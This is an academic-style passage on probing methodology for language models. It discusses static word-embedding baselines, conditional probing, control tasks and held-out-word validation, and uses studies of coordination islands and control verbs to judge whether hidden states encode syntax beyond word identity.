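Whether the object in "baked cookies and won" is a confound or part of the property depends on why objects make extraction worse. Fergus and colleagues suggest that listeners may first connect "what" to the earlier verb. If so, the object itself contributes to the difficulty, and a model that reads from left to right could be affected similarly. A direction that encodes objects would then represent a step in the process that causes the difficulty.

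Fergus and colleagues also cite an older proposal by Paul Hopper and Sandra Thompson that transitive phrases tend to carry a story forward. An object could then make the first half more prominent, which would interfere with a question about the second half. The object would again be a step, but further removed from extraction. If a syntactic rule referred to the object, however, the object would be part of the property, and Fergus and colleagues leave that possibility open.

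Their fourth experiment shows that the object can't be the whole property for people, because acceptability changed while the object stayed the same. Ratings rose by 0.50 points when the same questions followed a negated sentence with "and", which encourages people to see the two verb phrases as one event. They rose by another 0.44 points when the phrase in question also appeared in capitals. The first increase is weaker evidence because the ratings without a preceding sentence came from an earlier task, and any context might have helped, but neither problem affects the second increase.

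Phrases that contain an object but allow extraction, or that lack an object but block extraction, can test whether a learned direction encodes objects or extractability. A direction for objects should put "took an axe and whacked" near "baked cookies and won", while a direction for extractability should put it nearer "looked down and saw". None of the 16 phrases can provide this test.

### Does success with static embeddings rule out syntax?

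The GloVe result in the coordination study invites a short argument against the syntactic claim:

1. A classifier trained on static word embeddings predicts the labels.
2. So the words distinguish the classes without any sentence context.
3. The hidden states carry information about the words.
4. So the learned subspace separates the classes by their words.
5. Anything that the words predict without context is not syntactic.
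6. So the subspace is not syntactic.

Premise 1 is a measurement, and step 2 follows for this sample if the score is reliable. Premise 3 is well supported, at least for many layers. Step 4 does not follow. A hidden state in gpt2 contains 768 numbers, so it can hold word identity along one direction and the result of a syntactic computation along another. Training on gpt2's hidden states could have found either direction, and the GloVe classifier's success gives no information about which, because that classifier used different vectors.

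Premise 5 is also false. The difference between "told" and "promised" is available from static embeddings, yet it determines the grammatical relation between John and leaving. If the premise were not restricted to words out of context, it would exclude all of syntax. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if BERT gives every sentence a different set of vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the words in order.

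When static embeddings predict the labels perfectly, the separation between the classes doesn't favor a syntactic explanation over a lexical one. This is a serious problem for a study that relies mainly on separation, but it doesn't show that the lexical explanation is true. In the coordination study, the case for the lexical explanation also rests on examples such as "back and forth", which fall at the extractable end even though they don't contain a second verb phrase.

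If the static classifier had failed, that would also have been limited evidence. It would have counted against explanations based on the words themselves, but a static embedding does not encode how far apart two words are in a particular sentence. A structural probe could therefore beat every word-only baseline and still tend to link words because they are next to each other.

### Is lexical sensitivity simply what grammar looks like?

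Some linguists would reject the demand that a representation of grammar be independent of words. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that language consists of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function. Constructions can include particular words and restrict what goes in their open slots. For example, speakers can say "She told them something", but "She proclaimed them something" sounds odd.

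On this view, a subspace that encodes grammar should be sensitive to words. There is evidence that people's judgments work this way. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Ewa Dąbrowska, who found that particular words influenced ordinary speakers' judgments of long-distance dependencies more than linguists' judgments. *The discourse functions of grammatical constructions* (2023), a study with 680 participants, found that how much a construction put information in the background strongly predicted how well it combined with questions and similar structures. Requiring a subspace to represent extractability wholly independently of words may therefore mean requiring something that people don't have.

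A theory in which words matter has to explain which words matter and why. Weissweiler and colleagues discuss the pattern "X is the new Y", which allows new combinations such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense. The difference depends on whether X can plausibly play the cultural role that Y used to play, and a list of familiar examples would not capture that. Weissweiler and colleagues also say that productive constructions exist alongside memorized phrases. A subspace that responds to words may therefore encode the general pattern or only some stored examples.

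The constructional account of coordination refers to single events and prominence, and both still predicted ratings after Fergus and Goldberg controlled for transitivity. A direction that encoded only the presence of an object would therefore miss much of what matters on this account, so the account can't be used to defend the claim that such a direction encodes extractability. If every sensitivity to words counted as grammar, no lexical control could be evidence against a claim of this kind.

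Linguists also disagree about how much of an island effect comes from discourse. Webster, Cartner and colleagues (2025), in *Information structure alone cannot account for subject islandhood*, controlled for noun phrase complexity and dependency length. They still found that extraction from inside a subject was worse than from inside an object, across constructions that differ in which information they emphasize. They conclude that the effect has a syntactic component. Their result concerns subjects, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of coordination. Liu and colleagues favour discourse, frequency and memory as explanations for most islands, but think a syntactic or semantic constraint best explains one class of coordination islands.

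A researcher can state what the direction encodes precisely enough to test the claim, although an experiment on gpt2 can't settle this dispute about people. "The direction encodes whether the first verb has an object" and "the direction encodes how far the two verb phrases form one event" make different predictions about "took an axe and whacked". "The direction encodes extractability" makes no definite prediction about the object's role until the researcher says what extractability depends on.

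## Probes on static word embeddings as a baseline

A researcher who suspects that the words alone explain a result can measure how well those words predict the labels without the language model. The GloVe check on the 16 coordinated phrases did this. Such a check runs in minutes, so most of the work is making the comparison fair and interpreting the scores.

### Building the baseline

Suppose a linear probe on gpt2's hidden states at "and" separates phrases that allow extraction from phrases that block it. The matching baseline takes five steps:

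1. Choose the words that the model has processed by the position under study and that differ between the classes. For states at "and", these are the words of the first verb phrase.
2. Look up a static vector for each word.
3. Combine the vectors for each phrase into one input, usually by averaging them.
4. Train the same kind of classifier on these inputs as on the hidden states.
5. Test it on the same held-out items, and compare both scores with what a classifier would get by always choosing the more common class.

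The words in step 1 depend on the position. Boguraev and Mahowald tested the first verb and the first verb phrase, which suits the positions up to "and". In pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b, however, the strong effects came at the second verb, where a matching baseline would also include "saw" or "won".

Steps 2 and 3 require decisions about case, averaging and missing words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which uses static embeddings to check claims about language models' world knowledge, looks up GloVe vectors in lower case, takes the unweighted average over the words in a name that have a vector, and leaves out any name with none. If the static probe skips an item, the probe on the hidden states should skip it too, so that both scores are computed on the same data.

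Averaging word vectors discards their order, so "John promised Mary to leave" and "Mary promised John to leave" get identical vectors. A probe on these averages can't detect who leaves, and its failure would be weak evidence about whether the model had parsed the sentence. Concatenating the vectors keeps the order but makes the input longer and requires every phrase to have the same number of slots.

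Averaged vectors also can't distinguish two towns with the same name. *World Properties without World Models* addresses this by adding static vectors that include a separate one for each Wikipedia article. Any gain could come from the different training text, so the study also averages ordinary word vectors from the same training as a control.

### What a vector without context can carry

In the training text of a static embedding, "arrive" often occurs before "at" or "home" and rarely before an object, while "devour" nearly always has an object nearby. Static vectors reflect these neighbouring words, so verbs that fit the same sentence patterns tend to get similar vectors.

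In *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings*, Kann, Warstadt and colleagues (2018) tested how well a classifier can predict which sentence patterns a verb allows from the verb's word embedding. They labelled 515 English verbs with these patterns, following a 1993 catalogue by the linguist Beth Levin. "Drop", for example, allows both "Jessica dropped the vase" and "The vase dropped", whereas "blow" allows "Jessica blew the bubble" but not "The bubble blew". They then trained a small neural network on the verbs' GloVe vectors and tested it on verbs outside its training data.

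The network correctly classified whether a verb allows the pattern without an object 85.5% of the time, compared with 66.8% for always answering "no". This distinction is close to the one that separates the 16 phrases, and the network made it without any sentence as input.

Other patterns were harder. Kann and colleagues mainly used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the labels, however unequal the classes are. The coefficient was 0.585 for "Sue loaded the truck with wood" but only 0.145 for "Sue loaded wood onto the truck". For "Liz gave the boy a gift", the network gave the same answer for every verb, so its accuracy was about 85% but its coefficient was zero. Kann and colleagues suspected a shortage of examples and drew no conclusion about GloVe from this result. Their caution was justified, because static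 vectors from a language model trained on far less text scored above 0.45 on the same pattern.

*Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (Yi, Bruno and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with BERT and three similar models, after correcting swapped counts for two of the five verb groups. With BERT's best layer, the coefficient for "loaded wood onto the truck" rose to 0.969. The comparison has a serious flaw, so the apparently huge benefit from context may not be real.

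Yi and colleagues made one vector per verb by averaging the verb's hidden states over sentences containing it, using only grammatical sentences. "Pour" therefore appeared in sentences like "Tamara poured water into the bowl" but never in "Tamara poured the bowl with water". A probe could recover a verb's label by detecting which sentence patterns the researchers had included in the average. The classifiers also differed, since Kann and colleagues trained a neural network on half of the verbs, while Yi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on three quarters of them. A fairer test would put every verb into the same neutral sentences and give both kinds of vector to the same classifier.

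Static vectors can also understate how much the words themselves reveal. The verb "run" and the noun "run" share one vector, which mixes the contexts of both. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained separate vectors for the two uses. This raised the correlation between verb-pair similarity and human ratings by 0.016 to 0.033 at every vector size they tried, while nouns gained much less. The paper describes verbs as a known weak point of static embeddings, which is a problem for a baseline meant to rule out verb class as an explanation.

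### Which grammatical properties the words predict

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured how well a linear probe on English fastText vectors predicts several grammatical properties of words in audiobook sentences:

| Property | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | accuracy | 0.628 |
| Dependency label (such as "subject") | accuracy | 0.417 |
| Depth of the word in the sentence's tree | R² | 0.030 |
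| Position of the word in the sentence | R² | 0.012 |
| Total depth of the tree | R² | 0.012 |
| Number of words in the sentence | R² | 0.009 |

R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains, so fastText accounts for only 3% of the variation in depth. The pattern makes sense because most words have a usual part of speech but can occur at almost any depth. A static baseline therefore accounts for a large part of a hidden-state probe's performance on part of speech but almost none of its performance on depth, where a researcher has to look for other confounds, such as the distance between words.

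Static vectors can score well above 62.8%. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) reports 95% accuracy for 14 Polish parts of speech from fastText vectors, against 22% for always choosing the most common one. fastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, which may help with Polish endings. The study's Word2Vec vectors, which don't use such pieces, scored about 10 points lower on average across the categories tested but still beat the majority baseline every time.

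Pimentel and colleagues' fastText probe for English left little uncertainty about part of speech, which also suggests accuracy well above 62.8%. Shen and colleagues used only 100-dimensional vectors and a linear probe. A weak baseline like this one makes hidden states look better by comparison, so it is worth trying more than one set of vectors.

### Two ways to compare the scores

With R for the model's representation, B for the static baseline and Perf for a probe's test score, the obvious comparison is

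Perf(R) − Perf(B).

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call this baselined probing. It shows which input predicts the labels better, but not what R adds to B, because the two may predict different cases well.

They propose conditional probing instead, which gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B;R]) − Perf([B;0]).

Here [B;R] is the vectors B and R joined end to end, and [B;0] replaces R with zeros so that both probes have inputs of the same length. The comparison measures only how much the representation improves on predictions that the probe can already make from the words.

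Take 100 tokens with two equally common labels. The word fixes the label for 90 of them, and the other 10 are ambiguous, as "love" is between noun and verb. Suppose the representation carries the label for those 10 tokens and nothing about the rest:

- A probe on B gets 90 right and guesses half of the other 10, for a score of 95.
- A probe on R gets 10 right and guesses half of the other 90, for a score of 55.
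- A probe on both gets all 100 right.

Baselined probing gives 55 − 95 = −40, and conditional probing gives 100 − 95 = +5. By the first measure, the representation is much worse than looking words up in a table. But it resolves every case that the table can't, and this is reflected in the second measure. Even +5 understates its contribution, because the baseline guessed half of the ambiguous tokens correctly by chance.

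*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compares how well fastText and a multilingual version of BERT predict brain activity. fastText had the higher average score in all three languages, but the study still found a unique contribution from context, which comparing only the average scores would have missed.

A negative result from baselined probing is hard to interpret. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) tested classifiers on questions in seven languages. In Arabic, a decision-tree method using surface features reached 97.4%, while the best probe on a language model's states reached 85.7%. These scores don't show whether the states would help with the remaining 2.6%. Part of the gap comes from the choice of classifier, since linear models on the surface features scored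 90.9%. In English, Japanese and Korean, probes on the model's states scored 10 to 20 points higher than the surface baselines.

### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues interpret the conditional score as a measure of usable information, which is the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. They add this restriction because the standard mathematical measure, which Pimentel and colleagues used, ignores how hard the information is to extract. By that measure, a code that assigned a different whole number to every sentence would contain as much information as BERT's states, even though a linear probe could extract almost none of it.

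Call that family V. It might contain all linear classifiers, for instance. For each token, a probe incurs a cost of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(Y|B) is the lowest average cost that any probe in V can reach when it predicts the label Y from B. The usable information that R adds beyond B is then

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

In the example with 100 tokens, a probe on B has zero loss on 90 tokens and a loss of 1 bit on each of the 10 ambiguous tokens, so its average loss is 0.10 bits. A probe on both B and R has zero loss, so adding R reduces the average loss by 0.10 bits. A probe on R alone has an average loss of 0.90 bits, so the baselined score is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 bits.

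With perfectly trained probes, the conditional score can't be negative, because a probe can ignore R by giving it zero weight. It also can't be lower than the baselined score, because adding B to R can't make the best probe worse. The difference between the two scores, here 0.90 bits, is the information the probe can get from the word but not from the representation.

Hewitt and colleagues used this difference to study two older models, ELMo and RoBERTa. Earlier work had found that ELMo's second contextual layer held less grammatical information than its first. Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes for part of speech, with ELMo's context-free layer as B. The baselined score fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second, but the conditional score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information already available from the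 word itself.

For dependency labels, the drop shrank from 0.18 bits to 0.13. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information missing from the input layer lasted much deeper into the network than baselined probing had suggested. Conditioning did not change the results for names or sentiment. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional score was 0.17 bits and the baselined score was 0.18. With perfect probes, the conditional score could not be lower than the baselined score, so a difference of 0.01 bits in these results means little.

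A conditional score can be positive even if the extra information didn't come from context, because the model may arrange facts about words in a way that suits a linear probe better than GloVe does. For example, if transitive verbs form two separate clusters in GloVe with other verbs between them, no single linear boundary can separate transitive verbs from the rest. A layer that moved the two clusters together would add usable information about transitivity even if it never used another word in the sentence.

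The encoding probe that Shen and colleagues propose has the same limitation. It reverses the direction of an ordinary probe by predicting hidden states from a list of features. The researcher removes one group of features and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. When they removed the syntactic features, prediction of BERT's states got worse even though fastText vectors were still in the list. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what lexical features can explain.

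But their fastText vectors predicted part of speech with only 62.8% accuracy, so a part-of-speech label can supply information about the word that the linear predictor couldn't get from its vector. The label could improve the prediction even for a model that ignored context. Adding word identity to the features would be a stricter test, and Shen and colleagues describe such a design in their introduction.

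### Why the 16 phrases leave no room for the model

The average GloVe vector of the first verb phrase predicts every group correctly, so Perf([B;0]) is 100% and adding the hidden states cannot raise it. The conditional score would therefore be zero for any model and any layer, whether the hidden states encoded a complete analysis of extraction or only copied the GloVe vectors.

A score measured in bits could still improve slightly when gpt2's states are added, because a classifier can label every phrase correctly without being certain. If the states raised the probability of the correct group from 0.80 to 0.99, the conditional score would be positive, but it would reflect greater confidence about phrases the probe could already classify from the words alone. The theory also assumes enough data to find the best probe. Joining a 300-number GloVe vector to a 768-number gpt2 state gives the probe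 1,068 weights to learn from 15 phrases, which is enough freedom to fit almost any labelling of them.

The GloVe baseline scored 75% on the first verb alone, so gpt2's hidden states could score higher there. But at that position, they can separate the groups only because the verbs differ. A higher score would mean that gpt2 has more useful information about verbs, not that it represents extraction. After the first verb phrase, the hidden states could reflect more of the structure, but the baseline already scores 100%, so they can't beat it.

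So this set of items can't show whether the hidden states contain anything about extraction beyond the words. More sentences from the same 16 phrases wouldn't help, since the baseline would sort those correctly too. It would be better to predict the human ratings instead of two groups, using all 33 phrases for which Boguraev and Mahowald built templates. Static vectors are unlikely to predict those ratings perfectly, which would leave room for the hidden states to do better. The sample would still be small, and it would need phrases like "took an axe and whacked", which allow extraction despite the object.

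### GloVe as the target of a probe

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, used static embeddings as a probe's target instead of its input. They trained a probe to recover GloVe distances from the hidden states of language models, as a control for probes that recover syntax.

One study of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters tested whether models whose hidden states yield more accurate syntactic trees also do better on tests of grammar. It used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. But tree accuracy and test scores could be correlated because some models have better hidden states in general. The study therefore included a control probe intended to measure that general quality without measuring syntax.

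For each sentence, Agarwal and colleagues paired words with the same detailed part-of-speech tag. They trained a linear map so that the distance between the two words' hidden states, after mapping, matched the distance between their GloVe vectors. Because both words had the same tag, the probe couldn't succeed just by separating nouns from verbs. As a check, they put each of 500 words into 10 very different sentences. After the mapping, a word's position hardly varied between sentences, so the probe had removed nearly all of the context.

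The syntactic probes predicted BLiMP scores poorly. The structural probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in overall scores, which was not statistically significant. Of the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, its accuracy was significantly related to scores on only one, the agreement of words like "herself" with the nouns they refer to (adjusted R² of 0.268).

The control probe also significantly predicted one phenomenon, how well models handle irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken" (adjusted R² = 0.299, p = 0.009 after correction for multiple tests). Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a warning against reading much into the agreement result. If a probe trained on word similarity can predict performance on one grammatical test, a syntactic probe's success on a single test is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

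The warning is reasonable, but the control doesn't account for the agreement result. Alone, it explained almost none of the variation in agreement scores, and the structural probe remained significant when both were in the same statistical model (p = 0.040). The control's relationship with irregular forms also lost significance when Agarwal and colleagues trained the control on the layers that worked best for a different syntactic probe. Irregular forms depend heavily on knowledge of individual words, so a link with a lexical probe is perhaps less surprising there than elsewhere in BLiMP.

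A similar control would be useful for claims about subspaces. If positions along a syntactic direction predict a model's behaviour, a researcher could check whether positions along a direction trained only on word similarity predict it equally well.

### GloVe, layer 0 or scrambled context

GloVe is trained separately from the models being probed, so it is a convenient common baseline for comparing many of them. It also has vectors for whole words, while a model's input embedding table may contain only pieces of a rare verb. But GloVe's training text and method differ from the model's, so a model can beat it by having better information about individual words, without using the sentence context.

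Using the model's own layer 0 as the baseline removes that difference, because every later hidden state starts from it. Hewitt and colleagues chose it for this reason. But besides bringing in context, later layers can combine the pieces of a split word and compute further facts about it, and a probe on layer 0 has no access to the results.

Agarwal and colleagues subtracted layer 0 from the later hidden states to reduce the influence of word meaning. In a residual stream, this leaves the sum of the layers' updates, which also depend on the word. The control probe still recovered GloVe-like distances from the states, so the subtraction can't have removed all of the lexical information. Conditional probing uses layer 0 better because it gives the probe the word vector explicitly instead of relying on subtraction to remove it.

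Another option is to run the word through the whole model without a sentence. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses isolated words as a baseline in ten language models, and compares them with the same words in a fixed question and in up to 50 natural sentences. This baseline includes everything the layers compute from the word itself, so it gives a fairer estimate of how much context contributes. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) uses the same idea to test probes that predict information about one word from the hidden states of other words. When the model received single words instead of sentences, accuracy was high only for the target word's own hidden states and no better than chance for those of other words. The information that probes found in the other words' hidden states in full sentences must therefore have come from context.

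A scrambled-context control keeps the same model and words but breaks the link between each word and its context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, used this control to test whether different models arrange about 300 words similarly. They placed each word in prompts about properties such as its category or sensory qualities, then randomly reassigned words to prompts. The models' arrangements were more similar to each other in the real contexts than in the scrambled ones, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The arrangements were also more similar to each other than to those of Word2Vec or GloVe.

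Agreement with the static embeddings was higher for words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec, but agreement under scrambling didn't depend on the number of neighbours. The static-embedding and scrambling controls therefore each remove something that the other leaves in, and researchers can learn more by using both.

For the coordinated phrases, a researcher could shuffle the words before "and". "Cookies" would still appear in only one group, so if the direction still separated the groups, word identity would be a likely explanation. If the separation disappeared, the direction might depend on syntax, or gpt2 might produce unusual hidden states for jumbled text. Static embeddings don't change when words are shuffled, so they avoid this ambiguity but can't test the effect of word order.

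The table lists the possible results of a static baseline. "Chance" means the score from always choosing the more common class, and "joint probe" means a probe on the static vectors and hidden states together.

| Result | What a researcher can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Static probe near chance, hidden states well above it | These word vectors don't explain the result | Whether word order, distance or better word vectors would explain it |
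| Hidden states beat the static probe, and the joint probe does too | The states add usable information about the labels | Whether that information comes from context or from better knowledge of the words |
| Static probe beats the hidden states, but the joint probe beats both | The states add something, although they predict less by themselves | Whether the addition comes from context |
| Static probe beats the hidden states, with no joint probe | The words are the better predictor for these classifiers | Whether the states add anything |
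| Static probe above chance but below 100%, joint probe no better | This probe found no added information in the states | Whether a different probe or more data would find some |
| Static probe at 100% | The words are enough to predict the labels in this sample | Whether the states contain the target property, which requires different items |
| Static probe and hidden states both near chance | Neither probe found the property | Whether the information is absent, the probe too simple or the data too few |

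## Word memorisation and holding out whole words

When static word vectors predict the labels, a probe may have memorized each word's label, or it may have learned something that the words in one class share, such as rarely taking an object. Testing the probe on words absent from its training data can partly distinguish these possibilities.

### Learning about one word instead of a pair

The problem became well known in work on hypernymy, the relation between a word and a more general one, such as "cat" and "animal". A classifier receives static vectors for two words and decides whether the second is a more general term for the first. In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues pointed out that such classifiers mostly learn about only one of the two words. If the training pairs include "dog, animal", "cat, animal" and "cow, animal", all labelled "yes", the classifier can learn to answer "yes" whenever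 the second word is "animal", even for "sofa, animal". This became known as lexical memorisation. Levy and colleagues proposed a lexical split, in which the training and test pairs have no words in common.

*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) compares a lexical split with a random one. It reports F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true pairs that the classifier finds. The best classifier based on word vectors scored 0.746 with the random split and 0.637 with the lexical split.

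Memorization probably can't explain that whole drop. Another method in the same comparison scores pairs with a fixed formula based on how informative each word's typical contexts are. Its only tunable settings were a threshold and the number of contexts, so it couldn't memorize words, yet its F1 fell even further, from 0.589 to 0.464. The lexical split seems to have produced a harder test. It also reduced the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335, because pairs that mixed training words with test words had to be removed. A low score on unseen words is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a method that can't memorize would do on the same test.

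Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that the lexical split is always the right test, because in most applications at least one of the two words will be familiar, and knowing that "animal" is often the general term is useful. That is a fair point about applications, but it doesn't support a claim that the classifier has learned the relation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A lexical split keeps a probe from scoring well on test words by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead measured how well a probe can do by memorization alone. For part of speech, their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. "Ran" might be tagged as an adjective and "bakery" as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorize each word's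 tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that weren't in its training data.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% with the real tags and 71.2% with the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was barely better at the real task but much better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Reducing it to 10 hidden units cut its control accuracy to 80.6% but barely changed its real accuracy, which was 97.2%.

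Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which gives the probe an extra cue. The conditional probing results for the same two layers are consistent with this.

### Is memorization a fault?

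Pimentel and colleagues question penalizing memorization, since learning a language includes learning its words. They also find the control task unlike language, because it gives even an ambiguous word such as "love" a single tag. The ideal solution to the task is therefore a lookup table that returns the training label for known words and the most common label for all others. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is right for a fifth of them, the table scores 96% without using a language model.

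Their objection is a good argument against routinely choosing the probe with the highest selectivity, but a weaker defence of a claim about a learned subspace. In a control task, the probe memorizes labels that the researcher supplied, so success requires only that the language model's states identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it, which follows from their aim of measuring all the information in a representation. But most claims that a model encodes a property are meant to be about the model.

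Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem. Control tasks are supposed to measure the probe, but the score also depends on the representation. They trained a prefix of 200 vectors which, placed before the input, makes GPT-2 output a word's part of speech, while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. They compared this with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

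| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control task | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Neural network probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, but it learns almost nothing from the random model. Always choosing the most common tag there would score 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control task. A strong method can learn random labels only if the states make the words easy to identify.

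Low selectivity is still useful for assessing a lexical confound because it shows that this probe could use word identity in these states, although it doesn't show that the probe did so on the real task.

High selectivity is easier to overinterpret. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a control task to check a probe trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature will have a clear meaning. The probe predicted parts of speech with 88% accuracy from features of Llama-3-8B's layer 30, but it reached only 54% on the control task, which gives each word a random tag. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that "lexical identity plays a minor role".

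A different baseline in the same paper makes that conclusion doubtful. A probe on the model's input embeddings, which contain no sentence context, also reached 88%, so the words alone were enough to achieve the result. The control task counts against a probe that learns an arbitrary list of words and tags, but real tags aren't arbitrary. Nouns tend to have similar vectors, and a probe can learn roughly where they are. Random tags destroy this pattern, so a control task can't detect a distributional confound that depends on it.

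### Holding out items and holding out words

Suppose a dataset contains "John promised Mary to leave" and "Peter promised Anna to wait". Item-out validation tests the probe on the first sentence after training it on all the others, including the second. The probe can then label the first sentence correctly by memorising which label goes with "promised". Word-out validation removes every sentence containing "promised" from the training data.

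Some recent studies hold out whole words by design. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) probed hidden states for whether the subject of a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" is singular or plural. They put all prompts that shared a noun into the same fold, the part of the data held out in one round of testing, so a probe trained on prompts with "keys" was never tested on that word. Probes they trained on shuffled labels scored below 56% on sets with two equally common answers.

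Word-out validation is harder to apply to natural text because the words missing from a training set are mostly rare. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) deals with this by splitting the training sentences randomly in half and training on only one half. Words that occur only in that half count as seen, and words that occur only in the other half count as unseen. Because the split is random, the two groups are comparable, and any difference in accuracy between them estimates memorization with the real labels.

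The study probed a Czech-to-English translation model for part of speech. After training on 50 sentences, a linear probe on static vectors scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones, a gap of about 24 points. On contextual states the gap was about 3 points. With 30,000 training sentences, the gap for static vectors shrank to 5.4 points and the gap for contextual states disappeared. These figures mainly concern uncommon words, because a word that occurs in ten training sentences has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling entirely in the unseen half.

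A study of idioms allows a direct comparison between holding out phrases and holding out their verbs as well. Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023), in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, trained probes to decide whether a phrase such as "blow the whistle" was idiomatic or literal in each sentence, using 28 phrases in 1,205 sentences. In one set-up they held out seven phrases at random, so a verb such as "blow" could occur in both training and test. In the other, they held out seven phrases whose verbs occurred in no other phrase. The score was how often a probe would rank an idiomatic sentence above a literal one, where chance is 0.5. Holding out the verbs lowered this score from 0.772 to 0.749 for GloVe and from 0.852 to 0.841 for BERT.

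The drops are small and may not be due to the verbs, because the second set-up always tested the same seven phrases. Klubička and colleagues repeated the training 50 times, but this can't show whether a different seven would have been equally hard. The phrases in their data can be either idiomatic or literal, which is useful because a held-out verb isn't tied to a single label.

### Control verbs in three languages

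Each verb has only one label in the dataset of Lu and colleagues, who studied whether language models contain information about grammatical control that the models fail to use in their answers. For each of English, Chinese and German, the dataset has eight sentences with object-control verbs (like "told") and eight with subject-control verbs (like "promised"), making 48 in total.

Lu and colleagues asked seven models who would leave and trained linear probes to answer the same question from the hidden states. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25.0% of the subject-control items correctly, but a probe reached 90.3%. When asked instead to choose the better paraphrase, the much larger Qwen3-14B Instruct scored 58.3% on subject control, and a probe scored 100%. They take such gaps as evidence that the information is present in the model but doesn't reach its output.

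That argument fails if the probe has merely memorized verbs, and they tested this possibility. The 48 sentences use 32 different main verbs, but the subject-control half uses only nine. All eight German items use "versprach" ("promised"). Four of the English items use "promised" and the other four each use a different verb, while the eight Chinese items share three verbs. With item-out validation, the probe has therefore nearly always seen the verb of a held-out subject-control sentence in training.

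In word-out validation, Lu and colleagues held out one verb at a time, along with all its sentences. The table gives the accuracy on subject control, averaged over three training runs, at the layer with the highest item-out score. These probes used the hidden states at two words, the second noun and what Lu and colleagues call the predicate.

| Model | Item-out | Word-out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 0.917 | 0.500 |
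| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 0.903 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.625 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.611 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 0.750 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 0.986 | 0.972 |

Object-control scores changed little in any model. Lu and colleagues conclude that, for subject control, the probes on the six smaller models depend on which verb is used, and that Qwen3-14B represents the control relation itself. They therefore limit their strongest claim about subject control to the 14B model.

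### What would a pure memorizer score?

Four of the models score well below 0.5, which is odd because 0.5 is chance on a question with two answers. The probe for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct gets only 2 of the 24 items right, whereas random guessing on unseen verbs would get about 12, so its answers are consistently wrong.

The design of the test can explain this. All subject-control items have one label and all object-control items have the other. When "versprach" is held out, the training data contain 24 object-control items but only 16 subject-control ones, which favours "object control" as the answer for an unfamiliar verb. The only German sentences left in training are the eight with object control, so a probe that can detect German in the hidden states will also learn to associate it with object control, which is the wrong answer for "versprach". Lu and colleagues describe this fold as a strong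 test of generalization across languages, but the language is also a misleading cue. A probe could get 8 of the 24 items wrong on this fold alone.

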